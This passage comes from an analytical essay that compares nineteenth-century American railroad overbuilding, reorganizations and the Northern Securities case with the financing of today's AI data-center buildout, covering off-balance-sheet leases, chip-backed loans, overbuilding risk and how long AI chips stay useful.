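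Investors with lower-ranking claims generally lost more. Daggett compared the securities' market value a year before failure with the value of their replacements a year after reorganization. Bonds secured on branch lines gained 14%, general mortgage bonds lost 7%, and bonds ranking behind those lost 54%. Ordinary shares were an exception, losing only 21% even after their holders had paid in new cash. Prices for other railroads' securities hardly changed over the same period, so the losses came mostly from the failures and reorganizations.

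Reorganizers also wanted to keep speculators from taking over the rescued companies, so five of the seven reorganizations set up voting trusts. Shareholders handed their shares to trustees, usually five people for five years, who voted the shares while the owners kept the dividends. The Reading's trust could not end until the company had paid its preferred shareholders a 4% dividend for two consecutive years, so it lasted three years longer than planned.

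Daggett thought the bankers were a good influence because they wanted a healthy railroad whose securities would rise. Law professor Stephen Lubben disagrees in *To Protect Their Interests* (2026). He traces large reorganizations to the financier Jay Gould, whose Texas & Pacific went through receivership in 1885, and argues that Gould's main aim was to keep control of the railroad. In his view, Morgan adopted Gould's system and gave it better publicity, and corporate bankruptcies still work in much the same way.

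Some of Daggett's own evidence supports Lubben. Under a strict ranking of claims, shareholders would have lost everything before any bondholder lost a dollar, but shareholders who paid their assessments kept a stake while lower-ranking bondholders lost half their money. And when the Moore family's group reorganized the healthy Rock Island line in 1902, it gave preferred shareholders the right to elect most of the directors, so about $22.5 million of preferred shares was enough to control a system with $320 million of stocks and bonds. Daggett warned in 1908 that a bad year could wipe out the system's thin surplus, and the Rock Island went into receivership in 1915. But most of the loss in the 1890s reorganizations fell on riskier securities, as a creditor protection scheme would require, so Lubben's account fits the insiders' motives better than all of the results.

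Lower interest payments would not last if rate wars resumed, so the bankers also encouraged rivals to own shares in each other, an arrangement contemporaries called a "community of interest." In the earlier example of two parallel lines, a price cut to $2.90 a ton earned one line $900,000 and cost the other $1,000,000. Someone who owned half of each line would lose $50,000, so they would have no reason to start a rate war. Around 1900, the Pennsylvania Railroad bought large blocks of shares in the Baltimore & Ohio, the Chesapeake & Ohio and the Norfolk & Western. Similarly, in AI, Google and Amazon both own shares in Anthropic, and Google sells competing models.

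By 1906 seven groups of investors, including those led by Morgan, the Union Pacific's Edward Harriman and the Great Northern's James J. Hill, controlled about two thirds of the country's railroad mileage. The network had reached 207,977 miles by June 1903, according to the official *Abstract of Statistics of Railways in the United States*.

### Northern Securities

The Northern Pacific and the Great Northern ran roughly parallel from the Great Lakes to Puget Sound. After the Northern Pacific failed in 1893, its bondholders planned to give the Great Northern's shareholders half of the reorganized company's stock and have the Great Northern guarantee its bonds. The Supreme Court stopped that plan in 1896 because Minnesota law barred mergers between parallel lines.

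Hill and Morgan's group then bought control of the Northern Pacific as individuals, and in 1901 the two railroads jointly bought almost all of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy, which gave them a route into Chicago. Harriman wanted part of the Burlington for the Union Pacific. When Hill and Morgan refused, he tried to buy the Northern Pacific. His buying drove up its share price and set off a brief market panic. He got $78 million of its $155 million of stock, a bare majority. But he held less than half of the common shares, and the company could retire the preferred shares that made up the rest of his holding.

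To prevent another attempt, Hill and Morgan formed the Northern Securities Company in New Jersey in November 1901. Shareholders in the two railroads traded their shares for shares in the new company, which soon owned more than 90 percent of the Northern Pacific and more than 75 percent of the Great Northern. The federal government sued in 1902 under the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890, which bans combinations in restraint of trade.

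Northern Securities' lawyers argued that the two railroads still ran separately, that rates had fallen, and that less than 3% of their interstate business moved at rates the two could set alone. The Supreme Court ruled against the company 5–4 in *Northern Securities Co. v. United States* (1904). Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that the government had to show only that the combination tended to restrain trade, not that rates had gone up. He reasoned that the combination met that test because one company now had the power to end competition between the two lines.

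The order barred Northern Securities from buying more of either railroad's stock, voting the shares it held, or receiving dividends on them. It did not require Hill, Morgan or anyone else to sell their holdings. Northern Securities could return the shares to its own shareholders, and in 1905 it gave them stock in both railroads in proportion to their stakes. Harriman sued to recover the Northern Pacific shares he had put in, which would have given him control of the line, but he lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Harriman v. Northern Securities Co.* (1905). The same people therefore still owned most of both railroads, which together still owned the Burlington.

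Justice David Brewer, whose vote decided the case, thought Congress could not stop a single investor from buying a majority of both lines with his own money. But he objected to a corporation created to combine them, because a chain of such companies could let three or four people control all the country's railroads.

The ruling stopped competing railroads from using a holding company to merge without review. It did little about railroads that had already merged, rivals that owned shares in each other, or the rates of a railroad with no competitor. Congress dealt with rates separately. The Great Northern, the Northern Pacific and the Burlington merged in 1970, with the government's approval.

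### Were the western lines a mistake?

The historian Richard White argues in *Railroaded* (2011) that the western lines came too early and that the men who ran them were incompetent. According to Zweifel-Keegan's summary in *A view from DC*, White describes promoters who used political favors and investment mania to enrich themselves and built giant companies that then failed. The railroads created demand for western land through promotions on an unprecedented scale, rather than responding to existing demand. White objects that America built too many railroads too soon, not that it built them at all.

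Others see the losses as the cost of building a network the country needed. Ahamed, who studies the crash, points out that the railroads survived it and helped drive American growth for half a century. Demand eventually caught up with the network. Railroad revenue rose from $1.3 billion in 1899 to $2.3 billion in 1906, and by then some lines were so short of cars and yards that several states passed laws about the shortages. In the seven reorganizations Daggett studied, the replacement securities were worth $548 million one year after reorganization and $1.2 billion at the end of 1906. Investors who had sold in the 1890s got none of that increase.

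The disagreement is partly about the cost of waiting for traffic. A line that costs $1 million and earns nothing for ten years has cost its backers about $1.8 million if they could have earned 6% elsewhere. Building it ten years later would have saved most of the difference, unless the line itself brought the traffic. The Great Northern is some evidence for White. Hill built it west to the Pacific without a federal land grant, finished it ten years after the Northern Pacific, and kept it solvent through the 1890s, when the Northern Pacific failed. But the Northern Pacific had already helped to settle the country Hill was building into, so his success does not show that the first line could also have been built later.

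Railroad overbuilding also harmed people who had not invested in it. The slumps put many people out of work, and the railroads helped the army take control of Native American land. Any account of whether the building was worthwhile should include these harms. The country could also have built its railroads with fewer failures. Daggett thought government supervision of new stocks and bonds would have prevented many of the bankruptcies while slowing construction less than people claimed.

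### Ahamed's comparison with AI

Ahamed thinks the AI boom may follow the same course as the railroads of the early 1870s. He expects AI companies to spend $800 billion to $1 trillion a year for the next few years, or 2% to 3% of GDP. Railroad construction averaged about 2.5% of GDP through the 1870s and 1880s and reached nearly 5% in the early 1870s. In both cases, he argues, companies may know that the industry is building too much, but each thinks the winners will earn so much that it cannot risk holding back.

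Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for much of the AI boom out of profits, which reassured investors, but Ahamed thinks this is changing. More data centers now depend on bonds, loans from private credit funds, and special-purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own one project and borrow against it. He compares the war in the Middle East with the Franco-Prussian War, because both made long-term money scarcer while companies still had much left to build. An AI startup could run out of cash before it reached its investment goals, as Cooke did, and frighten investors away from the whole industry. He also compares today's private credit funds with Cooke's bank, because they lend for long periods while some of their investors want their money back.

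He does not expect AI to disappear. He thinks the 1873 crash set the railroad network back by about five years, after which it grew again. "Be optimistic about the boom, but don't buy the stock," he said in an interview keenon published in *Around the World in One Long Depression*.

His comparison is most useful for showing how a credit shortage can stop construction across an industry within weeks. It is a weaker guide to how bad the slump afterwards would be, because by his own account the panic of 1873 became a long depression only because of a currency blunder. Railroads also raised more than three quarters of their money from bonds from the start, while the big technology companies began the AI buildout with large profits, so the danger he describes depends on how much AI companies now rely on borrowing.

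## How the AI buildout is financed, and whether it is overbuilding

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Alphabet (Google's parent) spent about $97 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), a paper for a September Brookings conference, Columbia finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that they will spend over $800 billion in 2026. That would exceed their combined operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment, for the first time. The paper also estimates the cost of the whole American buildout and explains how outside lenders are filling the gap between spending and cash flow.

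### What a gigawatt costs

Builders measure data centers by the electricity they draw. Van Nieuwerburgh starts with a campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much as 170,000 American homes. Cooling and other overhead leave about 167 megawatts for computers. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws roughly 142 kilowatts, so the campus holds about 1,170 racks. At $4 million each, the racks cost $4.7 billion, and other computing equipment brings the total to $5.6 billion. The building costs another $2.2 billion and the power connections $0.4 billion.

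Five such campuses together draw a gigawatt (GW) and cost $41 billion. Computing equipment costs $28 billion, the buildings $11 billion and power $2 billion. Railroads spent most of their money on things that lasted for decades, but AI campus owners spend two thirds of theirs on equipment they will have to replace much sooner.

EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) reports that in his central scenario, companies finish 182.8 GW in the United States from 2025 through 2032 and another 117.2 GW later, and never finish 226.9 GW, about 43% of the pipeline. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the first 182.8 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. His total for the eight years is $10.3 trillion because he assumes that the cost of a gigawatt rises 4% a year, to about $54 billion by 2032, and because companies will spend money before 2033 on campuses that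 open afterwards. That averages $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.63% of GDP.

The paper's March draft estimated only $8.2 trillion and 2.8% of GDP. It multiplied a round 200 GW by a cost per gigawatt that did not rise over time. Other forecasts vary just as much. Goldman Sachs cites estimates of $4 trillion to $8 trillion over five years.

Spending as a share of GDP depends much more on how many campuses companies finish than on how fast the economy grows. Van Nieuwerburgh discussed this in an October podcast, Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026). According to the Chinese account and transcript in 许's *史上最大投资潮*, he calculated that the average share would fall to about 3.5% with nominal growth of 5% a year, and to about 3% with real growth of 4%, which would require an AI productivity boom. If companies spent a quarter less than he projects, it would be about 2.7%.

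His other important assumption is that as the cost of a given calculation falls, companies will do more computing, so the newest racks will still cost more each year. He counts in gigawatts, so if AI companies ran out of profitable uses for the extra computing and needed fewer gigawatts, his estimate would be too high.

### Why the railroad figures disagree

Van Nieuwerburgh puts railroad investment at 2.24% of GDP, which makes the AI buildout about 60% larger relative to the economy. Other estimates for the railroads are much higher, such as the 6.0% that the venture investor Tunguz lists in *Just how much are we spending on AI?* The figures for AI also vary. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) divided the combined capital spending of the same five companies by US GDP.

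| What is counted | Period | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | Average, 1870 to 1890 | 2.24% | Van Nieuwerburgh, September |
| Railroads | Average, 1865 to 1890 | 2.4% | Van Nieuwerburgh, March |
| Railroads | 1870s boom | 2% to 3% | Ahamed |
| Railroads | 1870 | 6.0% | Tunguz |
| Five AI spenders | 2025 | 1.2% | Wachter and Wachter |
| Five AI spenders | 2026, forecast | 2.4% | Wachter and Wachter |
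| Five AI spenders | 2027, estimate | 3.4% | Wachter and Wachter |
| US AI buildout | Average, 2025 to 2032, projected | 3.63% | Van Nieuwerburgh, September |

The railroad figures differ mostly because some are averages and others are for single years. An average over 1870 to 1890 includes 1875, when companies laid less than a quarter of the track they had laid in 1871. Van Nieuwerburgh said in the podcast that railroad investment passed 4% of GDP in some years. His projected average for AI is above the railroad average but below the railroads' peak years, so a Columbia Business School summary was wrong to describe it as larger than the railroad boom at its peak.

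The rest of the gap comes from poor data. The US government did not publish national income figures until the 1930s, so economists have had to reconstruct GDP for the 1870s from censuses and scattered records. Railroad spending is also uncertain. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure is too low because it omits locomotives and cars. An estimate based on the face value of railroad securities would be too high, because construction companies like Crédit Mobilier inflated their bills. Even for the telecom boom of 1996 to 2003, his estimate changed from 0.8% of GDP in March to 1.10% in September. It is plausible that the AI buildout will be larger than the railroads on average, but the precise ratio means little.

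The AI figures in the table also have problems. Wachter and Wachter divide worldwide spending by American GDP and include Amazon's warehouses, both of which raise the share, but they leave out data centers that the five companies rent, which lowers it. Epoch AI avoids some of these problems by measuring what companies have already spent in the United States. It adds together official figures for data center construction, the growth in computer spending above its 2015 to 2022 trend, and an estimate for networking equipment. In late 2025, for example, the world was spending about $36 billion a year on network switches for data centers, and it assigns 70% of that, or $25 billion, to the United States. Epoch AI's measure covers only past spending, while most of Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion has yet to be spent.

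The buildout has added less to the economy than its share of GDP suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that it has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment, or by about 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices. So if construction stopped, American factories and builders would lose much less than 3.63% of GDP in orders, but the fall in share prices could do as much damage as the lost construction.

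### Who owes what at Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, which will draw about 2 GW, shows how a company can use a data center without owning most of it or reporting the debt. Meta began the project alone, then sold 80% to funds managed by Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture, a special-purpose vehicle called Beignet, borrowed $27 billion by selling bonds.

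The project is worth about $30 billion, so debt covers 90% of it. Meta's own debt was 25% of its assets at the end of 2025. The $30 billion probably does not include the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, buildings and power for 2 GW would cost $26 billion, and a campus filled with chips would cost $82 billion.

Beignet will repay its bonds from the rent that Meta pays as the only tenant. The bonds run until 2049, and investors wanted assurance that the rent would continue until then. Meta did not want to commit for 20 years, so it signed a series of five four-year leases starting in 2029. At the end of each lease, it can leave all or part of the campus.

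To make up for this, Meta gave a residual value guarantee. If Meta leaves, Beignet puts the buildings up for sale, and Meta pays the difference if they sell for less than an agreed minimum. According to the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?*, the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, which include every date when Meta could leave early.

Suppose Meta leaves in 2037, when Beignet still owes $20 billion and the agreed minimum is also $20 billion. Who loses money then depends on the sale price and whether Meta can pay.

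| Outcome | Sale price | Meta pays | Bondholders get | Owners get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers are still scarce | $24 billion | Nothing | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| Demand is weak and Meta can pay | $12 billion | $8 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| Demand is weak and Meta cannot pay | $12 billion | Nothing | $12 billion | Nothing |

In the second case Meta bears most of the loss, and Blue Owl's funds lose whatever part of their $2.5 billion they have not already earned back. Bondholders lose only in the third case, which is why Standard & Poor's rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta itself. But the three outcomes are not equally likely, because Meta would be most inclined to leave when AI demand was weak, which is also when buyers would offer the least for an empty data center.

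Meta does not report the full obligation. It must eventually either renew the leases or honor the guarantee, but American accounting rules require a company to record such a commitment only if it is at least 70% likely, and neither one alone meets that threshold. 许 reports that Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum." The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of lease commitments across all the hyperscalers, of which $660 billion were not on their balance sheets.

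This accounting is expensive for Meta. The bonds yield 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference adds over $5 billion in interest, which Meta will cover through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta accepts the cost because investors value it as a software company with few physical assets, and keeping this valuation is worth far more than $5 billion.

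A railroad of the 1880s usually issued the bonds, owned the track and ran the trains itself. When traffic fell short, the railroad went bankrupt. At Hyperion those roles are split, so Beignet could fail while Meta carried on. The nearest railroad equivalent is a strong line that leased a weaker one and guaranteed its debts, as the Great Northern planned to do with the Northern Pacific in the 1890s. Like Crédit Mobilier, Beignet is a separate company that makes it harder for outsiders to see the true cost of construction. But Crédit Mobilier's owners also ran the railroad that paid its bills, and they used the company to take money from the railroad's other investors. At Beignet, independent lenders set the price of the bonds, and Meta pays the extra cost.

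### Loans on chips

Frontier labs have weaker credit than Meta, so they need other companies to back their financing. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a vehicle to raise about $35 billion for Anthropic's computing, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. The vehicle buys racks of Google-designed chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years, and repays its lenders from Anthropic's payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can claim the racks. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, supports $30 billion of the debt, as Epoch AI explains, while the holders of the other $4.5 billion rely only on Anthropic's payments and the racks.

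Railroads bought locomotives in much the same way, through trusts that owned the engines and leased them to the railroad until it had paid for them. The future value of an old chip is far less certain than that of an old locomotive, which could still pull a train on another line.

Such support also helps chip companies sell chips. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave could not sell to others, through early 2032. CoreWeave borrows against the Nvidia chips it buys, and Nvidia's guarantee reassures its lenders, whose loans pay for more Nvidia chips. If demand fell, Nvidia would lose chip sales and have to pay for CoreWeave's unused capacity at the same time.

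By August 2026 Nvidia was promoting $500 billion of such financing. BCLP's *Keep the "Infra" in AI Infra* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the financing as a test of whether investors will treat computing power as infrastructure.

### Signs of overbuilding

Borrowing is rising quickly. The hyperscalers sold just over $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the BIS, the international organization of central banks. The Bank of England estimates that they will sell more than $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank warned in its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so that trouble at one company could spread to others.

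The Bank also estimated that six companies, the five above and SpaceX, have a total exposure of just over $4 trillion. This figure adds leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to existing debt (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). It measures what the companies have promised, and only some of it would turn into losses even in a bad slump.

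Heavy borrowing makes overbuilding more expensive, but it does not show that companies are overbuilding. Revenue is better evidence. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, Warren and Gildea (2026) of the newsletter Exponential View estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. They conclude that the AI buildout, unlike past booms that ended badly, has not yet outpaced demand from paying customers.

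They are less sure that revenue will cover the data centers companies have already ordered. It would have to grow 64% a year for two years. If today's yearly cost is 100, revenue is 143 and would have to reach about 385. At the 55% pace of recent growth in cloud spending, it would reach about 344, which is 11% too little, although the AI part of the cloud business is probably growing faster than the rest.

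Britain's railways looked just as healthy in 1845, but revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter in three years as new lines opened. Good returns on existing lines had helped persuade investors to finance too many new ones, so the 143% figure is weak evidence of how the data centers due in 2028 will perform. It could also overstate present demand if it includes rent that labs pay with money from their investors, some of whom are the cloud companies that receive the rent.

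Wachter and Wachter asked what AI companies must believe if their spending is rational. They found that the investment planned for 2027 makes sense only if the AI industry becomes about 2.7 times as productive. This shows how large the bet is, but British railway investors also made large bets, and many of them were wrong.

Gildea identified about 200 technology booms over three centuries that required a physical buildout. Three in four ended in a bust, with share prices falling a median of 58% within three years of their peak. That proportion may be too high, since historians are more likely to record a boom that ended in disaster.

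AI companies have one advantage over the railways of the 1840s. A half-finished railway line earned nothing, so shareholders who had lost faith in it often paid to finish it anyway. In a data center, the chips are the most expensive part and go in last. A company that doubts demand can finish the building, delay the chips and avoid up to two thirds of the cost, if its contracts allow it to cancel. Warren and Gildea say many orders can still be cut, but the purchase commitments in the Bank of England's $4 trillion figure suggest that others cannot.

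The data centers running today are therefore probably not surplus, and any overbuilding will show up first among those due to open in the next two or three years. How far the losses would spread depends on who holds the debt. Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count, which 许 reports, is that investors hold about $1.4 trillion of debt from structures like Hyperion's, including $700 billion to $800 billion held by banks. He does not call the boom a bubble, and he thinks these deals are safer in one respect than the mortgage vehicles that failed in 2008. Those vehicles borrowed for months at a time to hold loans that lasted for decades, while Beignet's bonds last as long as its leases could. The railroads that failed in 1893 had made the same mistake as the mortgage vehicles, paying for long-term purchases with short-term notes.

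### Making the debts visible

Van Nieuwerburgh's main proposal is disclosure. He wants regulators to find out, for every large project, who owns it, who holds its debt, who signed the lease, who gave a guarantee and who pays if demand falls short. Meta broke no rules, so the rules would have to change. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes American accounting rules, could require companies to record commitments like Meta's. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors, could require more disclosure of these commitments than the footnotes companies now provide.

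Hyperion's entry would be short, listing Blue Owl's 80% stake and Meta's 20%, the $27 billion of bonds, the next date Meta could leave, and the minimum Meta has guaranteed. A bank considering a loan to another of Meta's landlords could then add up what Meta would owe if it left several campuses in the same year.

The main value of disclosure is that it lets a regulator add up the demand that separate projects are counting on. Few people in the 1840s added up the traffic forecasts for Britain's proposed railways, so few noticed that they could not all come true. The same could happen with data centers if several developers each tell their lenders to expect the same few tenants. A regulator with all the leases could check whether those tenants had signed for enough space to fill every project, which a lender who sees only one project cannot do.

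Disclosure would not stop anyone from building. Daggett wanted the government to supervise each new issue of railroad securities. Doing the same for AI would go further than disclosure, but officials would have to judge whether a data center will have enough customers in ten years, which nobody has a good record of predicting. Publishing the commitments would require less of regulators and give them the information they need for any stricter rule. Companies will object that lease terms are trade secrets, but they could report them in confidence, and regulators could publish the totals.

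### Public backing and public stakes

The government could also support the borrowing directly. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal guarantee could make it easier to finance AI chips. Her remark caused an outcry, and within hours she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout the next day and said that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not want guarantees for its data centers. In October, however, OpenAI had asked the administration to expand a tax credit for chip factories to cover AI data centers.

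A government loan guarantee would shift risk to taxpayers when lenders start to worry. Suppose lenders provide $9 billion of the $10 billion needed to build a campus, which has a one in five chance of failing and being sold for $4 billion. Lenders then expect to lose $1 billion, and they charge enough interest to cover it. If the government guarantees the loan for free, the interest falls and taxpayers take on the expected loss. Developers will then build some campuses that would not be worth building at an interest rate that covers the risk, which would add to any overbuilding.

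The government could charge for its guarantee or take a share of the profits, though Congress asked the Union Pacific for neither. In this example, the government would need $1 billion up front or $1.25 billion from each campus that succeeded.

Investors may already be counting on some public help. During the pandemic, the Federal Reserve set up programs to buy corporate bonds. Tiger Brokers' *The Debt-Fueled AI Build-Out May Already be Too Big to Fail* suggests that these programs, though now dormant, still reassure bond buyers, who expect the Fed to step in again. Large companies with good credit were paying less than one percentage point more than the US government to borrow, close to the smallest gap on record. A promise like Sacks's is hard to keep once banks hold hundreds of billions of dollars of the debt, which is another reason to find out now who holds it.

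Public ownership is the more ambitious alternative. The government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, mostly in exchange for grants it had already promised. The Senate bill described earlier would take half the equity of certain AI companies. A stake gives the public a share of the gains if AI pays off, but it does nothing to prevent overbuilding and may encourage it, because a government that owns half a lab loses money when it tells the lab to slow down.

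A seat on the board also does not guarantee that officials will know what a company is doing. The government appointed directors to the Union Pacific's board, and one of them, Congressman James Brooks, obtained Crédit Mobilier shares for himself. The House censured him along with Oakes Ames.

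## What a bust in AI would leave behind

Many of the people who financed nineteenth-century railroads lost money, but farmers and factories went on using the track for decades. Mihir Kshirsagar, a former antitrust litigator who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, doubts that an AI bust would leave anything as useful. In an essay for Princeton CITP, he argues that investors lost heavily in the railroad, electricity and telecom booms, but everyone else gained lasting benefits because the equipment survived and its owners could not charge for most of the good it did.

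He thinks AI may not follow this pattern. Its chips last only a few years, and its owners can watch their customers' businesses and take a larger share of what those customers earn.

### How little the railroads kept

Kshirsagar takes his evidence on railroads from *Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg, 2024), which estimates how much the railroads added to the American economy and how much of that gain went to railroad investors.

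The argument starts from the observation that many American businesses were too small. In the census, manufacturers spent about 80 cents on materials, labor and capital for each dollar of sales. If a workshop spends $80 to make goods it sells for $100, its surplus is $20, but it cannot grow because it has few customers within reach. If a railroad lets it double its output, it spends $160 and sells $200 of goods, so its surplus rises to $40. The railroad may collect only a few dollars of that gain in freight charges.

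Hornbeck and Rotemberg compared changes in counties' market access and productivity between 1860 and 1880. A county's market access improves when it becomes cheaper to ship goods to places with many customers. When a county's access improved by one standard deviation more than another's, its productivity (sales minus costs) grew about 20% more. Railroads tended to build where business was already growing, so Hornbeck and Rotemberg checked that the result held after allowing for track laid nearby.

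Hornbeck and Rotemberg modeled the United States of 1890 without railroads, with freight moving by water and wagon. They modeled the whole country because one county may grow at another's expense, so comparing counties cannot show the national effect. Without railroads, productivity was 26.7% lower, a loss of $3.2 billion a year, while the whole network had cost about $8 billion. After adding $285 million of railroad earnings and a $414 million gain in farmland values, they estimated the annual return to society at 48%. Railroad investors received 7% of that return.

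The 26.7% loss depends heavily on immigration, because it assumes that the population would have been 66% smaller without railroads. If the population stays the same, the loss is 5.5%. With that figure and the other two amounts unchanged, the return to society would be about 17%, and investors would have received about a fifth of it. The 26.7% also assumes that farms were held back as much as factories were. Without that assumption, the loss is 16.5%.

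The model also gives a rough idea of what overbuilding was worth. Productivity in 1890 would have been 2.6% lower if the network had stopped growing in 1880, and 9.9% lower if it had stopped in 1870. The 40,000 miles built in the 1870s therefore added about 7.3 points, while the 75,000 miles built in the 1880s added 2.6, about a fifth as much per mile. The railroads as a whole were worth far more to society than they cost, but the last lines built in a boom may not have been.

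### Could AI's owners keep more?

Kshirsagar thinks railroads kept so little because they charged by weight and distance, could not see which farms were most profitable, and could not easily take up farming. He also thinks regulation held them back. But by his own account federal rules did not really bind the railroads until nearly two decades after 1887, so they cannot explain why investors received so little in 1890. Rate wars are a better explanation. Railroads were also less restrained than he suggests, since they charged more in towns that had no alternative and some owned coal mines.

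The largest AI companies know far more about their customers. A company that sells access to a model can see how much each customer uses it and for what. Google and Microsoft also sell office software, so they could copy a successful customer's product. Customers also rent the reasoning inside their products, while an earlier generation of startups rented only the servers their products ran on.

So far, though, competition has prevented sellers from taking much of the gain. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed the models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where a customer can switch models by changing one line of text. A leading model lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96% within a year, mostly to newer models from other companies. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 70% a year. Businesses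 that have built a model into their own systems switch more slowly than these customers.

Kshirsagar's two worries are also in tension because, as he acknowledges, AI companies that could capture most of their customers' gains would probably earn enough to avoid a bust. The bad outcome he describes after a bust therefore requires the survivors to gain pricing power they now lack, by buying up or outlasting their competitors.

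### How long a chip earns money

Cloud companies usually spread the cost of a server over five or six years. Amazon cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five in January 2025, according to IntuitionLabs, while Meta lengthened its own, according to Hashrate Index. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the real figure at one to three years. On physical wear, it cites an unnamed Google engineer who thought heavily used chips last one or two years, three at most.

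Records from working machines contradict the engineer. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, replaced six of its 1,056 newer Nvidia chips, a rate of less than 1% a year. Delta's A100 chips ran at only about 51% of capacity, according to Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. But Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran 27,756 older chips at over 80% for five and a half years, and only 0.4% had a memory error they could not correct. Google and Microsoft have kept chips in service for seven to nine years after launch.

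The stronger argument that AI chips have short useful lives is that newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so a data center that is short of power earns more by replacing its old ones. In December 2025, Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* noted that rents for Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, had fallen about 70% from their peak. Kshirsagar expected newer chips to make the H100 uneconomic at any rent, but H100 rents then rose.

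| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8.00 | Short-term |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Short-term |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Short-term |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $2.75 | Short-term |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Average of actual deals |

The contract prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, the October 2026 figure from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the rest from Zeoli. 정 (2026) reports in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that another index had the H100 at $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month, because companies that could not get newer chips were renting old ones. The cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100 chips, which date from 2020, until 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave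 proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

These rents all come from a boom, however, and a bust would lower them. Zeoli estimates that an H100 with its share of the server and network cost $40,000 in 2023, runs 6,132 hours a year, and costs about 40 cents an hour to keep running. At $2.35 an hour it earns about $12,000 a year after running costs, so a buyer who paid full price would need more than three years to recover the money. At $1 an hour it earns about $3,700, and recovery would take about eleven years. A buyer who paid $5,000 for the same machine at a bankruptcy auction would recover the cost at that rate in under a year and a half. The chip could therefore stay in use, as railroads did in receivership, at prices that would bankrupt an owner still paying off the original purchase.

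Very old chips can also be useful. *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built from 128 secondhand V100 chips, which cost $10,000 each in 2018 and now sell for about $60. The system ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for a year, and a copy would cost about $22,000. It used far more electricity than new equipment would, so it makes financial sense only where power is cheap.

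Kshirsagar predicted that two-year-old H100s would be "comparatively worthless" in a 2027 bust. That prediction now looks wrong, but even nine years of use is short compared with the life of railroad track.

### Buildings, power lines and downloadable models

About a third of the cost of an AI campus goes to the building and its power supply, which can last for decades. If companies finish the 182.8 GW of capacity that Van Nieuwerburgh projects by 2032, the buildings and power supply would cost about $2.4 trillion at today's prices. Forty-seven local phone companies went bankrupt in the telecom bust between 2000 and 2003, but much of the fiber laid in the 1990s is still in use.

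A data center is harder to reuse than fiber, though. A rack of ordinary servers often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while an AI rack can draw well over 100. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many older data centers cannot take AI racks without extensive rebuilding, and the next generation of racks may make today's buildings obsolete in the same way. A grid connection should hold its value better, because a manufacturer willing to move there could use the power too.

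Kshirsagar makes an exception for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nobody can repossess the downloaded copies if the developer goes bankrupt, and the weights, the numbers that training produces, do not wear out. In Zhang and colleagues' data, models lose revenue share mainly because competitors release better ones, so a bust that slowed new releases would let existing models hold their value longer.

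Open models also give old chips a use. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a paper from Ornn, a firm that sells data on computing prices, estimates that the cheapest suitable open model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed one. A free model running on a secondhand chip may be AI's closest equivalent to cheap track after a railroad crash. But a bust would also reduce the money for training new models. A model from 2026 could still answer questions in 2036, though its training data would not cover the years in between.

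### Who would buy the failed companies' assets

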